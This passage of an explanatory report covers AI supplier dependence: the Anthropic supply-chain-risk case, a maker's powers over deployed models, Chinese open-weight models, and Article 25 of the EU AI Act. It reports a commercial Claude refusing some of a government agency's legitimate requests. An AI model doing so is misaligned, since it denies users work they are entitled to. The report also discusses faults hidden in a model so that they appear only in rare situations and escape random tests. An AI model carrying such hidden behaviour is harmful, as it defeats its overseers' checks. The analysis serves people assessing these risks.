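Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate" describe hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any supplier that enforces terms the government dislikes. In the National Law Review's examples, a company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" access to its product, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" it. Most suppliers of hosted software can do both, so the majority's reading covers an ordinary feature of modular systems.

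On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case remained open in November, with the Pentagon's ban in force.

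### What a provider can still do after delivery

The department's case rested on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk to operations even if it has no wish to sabotage them.

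Anthropic answered that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it. It also gave the California court a detailed account of its powers over Claude Gov, and the government did not dispute that account. Those powers depend heavily on where the model runs.

| What the model's maker can do | Hosted by its maker | Claude Gov on military systems | Open-weight model on the user's computers |
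|---|---|---|---|
| Change the running model or switch it off | yes | no | no |
| Read the user's requests | often, within the contract | no | no |
| Block a request as it arrives | yes | no | no |
| Train the model beforehand to refuse tasks | yes | yes | yes, but the user can retrain it |
| Refuse to supply the next version | yes | yes | yes |

Michael's fear applies fully to systems in the "hosted by its maker" column, which include the online shop's assistant and most other commercial systems. It did not apply to Claude Gov, because Anthropic couldn't reach the deployed copies and had no technical way to enforce its two limits, which existed only as contract terms. In court, the government stopped relying on the idea that Anthropic could switch the system off.

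It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. The judge replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and that the government had given no evidence that these tests were inadequate. But tests of this kind do have limits. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random test requests reveal it is

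*P*(found) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test with 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects one request in 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. Random tests would do even worse against a fault that someone designed to appear only in a rare situation. The limits of testing are a good reason for caution with any language model, not just Anthropic's, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

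Training a model to refuse tasks is a more realistic concern. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, apparently because Anthropic had trained or configured it for the general public. Anthropic and its partners then arranged a suitable version. The agency could at least see the refusals, unlike a silent failure, but in wartime even a visible refusal could come at a bad moment.

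The customer can reduce this risk by testing a model on the tasks it cares about and keeping a version that performs them, which the supplier then can't withdraw. The supplier can still withhold newer models, so its power over the customer grows as the kept version falls behind.

### Models that nobody can switch off

One reason to run an open-weight model is to avoid this dependence on a provider. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published, they acknowledged that companies want alternatives to "a small number of proprietary model providers". They published their report on 20 November 2026.

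Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed this only after it had released the model, so Cursor's users had come to depend indirectly on Moonshot without knowing it.

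*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies told the committees they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies rent access to them, though that figure doesn't cover the cost of running a model on one's own computers. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones, which a company can train further on its own data. None of these reasons concerns protection from a provider's decisions, so independence may be more a welcome side effect of the switch than the main reason for it.

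Nobody knows how widely American companies use these models. At OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60% of American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairs warn that such data could understate the total because it leaves out models that companies run privately. It could also overstate the models' share, since developers who use such services are probably more interested than most in comparing prices.

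Besides maintaining the model, a company that runs the weights has to trust the people who trained it. In April the chairs had written to Airbnb about the risks of relying on Chinese developers. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) cites CrowdStrike research that linked security flaws in code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek to politically sensitive prompts. It also refers to a Chinese law that requires companies to give the security authorities technical help on request. That law matters most when a company sends its data to a model hosted in China. If the company runs the weights itself and blocks outside connections, Moonshot or Alibaba receives no data, but any flaw from training remains in the model.

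DoorDash treats everything these models produce as untrusted, including any action they propose. It accepts only secure file formats and checks each model file's hash. A matching hash proves that DoorDash has the file it meant to download, but the file could still be harmful, as LiteLLM's malicious release was despite its valid signature. Uren finds the report vague about specific dangers and argues that any AI system could have hidden faults, wherever it is made. He is right that the precautions should be the same, though a user may reasonably test more thoroughly when a foreign government has influence over the maker.

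Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports 12 nonbinding recommendations from the chairs, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government can take away even an open-weight model by forbidding people to use it. A military contractor that replaced Claude with Qwen in March might have to replace Qwen if Congress follows this advice.

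The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). This is plausible for the whole economy, because many companies don't know which models their suppliers use. The Pentagon had only one named supplier to remove and apparently still missed its 180-day deadline. A single company could move faster if it had kept the model as a separate module with its own tests. Airbnb could switch its support agent to another model and test the result, but Anysphere would have to repeat its training on a new base model. Both the chairs and Uren want the United States to support competitive American open-weight models, which would make companies independent of a provider without this political risk.

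### Who is responsible for a supplier's part

When a chatbot misinforms a customer, the company that put it on its website is usually held responsible, as Air Canada was. Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility in more detail, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. The online shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

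The Act places the main duties, including risk management, testing and record-keeping, on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, another company takes over these duties if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- changes such a system substantially, or
- uses an ordinary system for a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

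Suppose the shop's personnel department starts using the customer-service assistant to rank job applicants. The shop then becomes responsible for a high-risk system, even though it trained no model. The original maker must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to meet its duties. In effect, they must write down part of the interface contract. Volunteers who publish a free, open-source package are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. On a plain reading, a European company that downloads Qwen to build a hiring tool therefore needs a written agreement with Alibaba,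 which may be hard to get for a model that anyone can download without asking.

For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 25 would not have helped Windsurf even if its tool had been high-risk. It requires suppliers to provide information and assistance, but it doesn't require them to keep supplying the model or to give a minimum period of notice before they stop. Customers have to negotiate those terms, and a small company has little bargaining power with a provider that is short of capacity.
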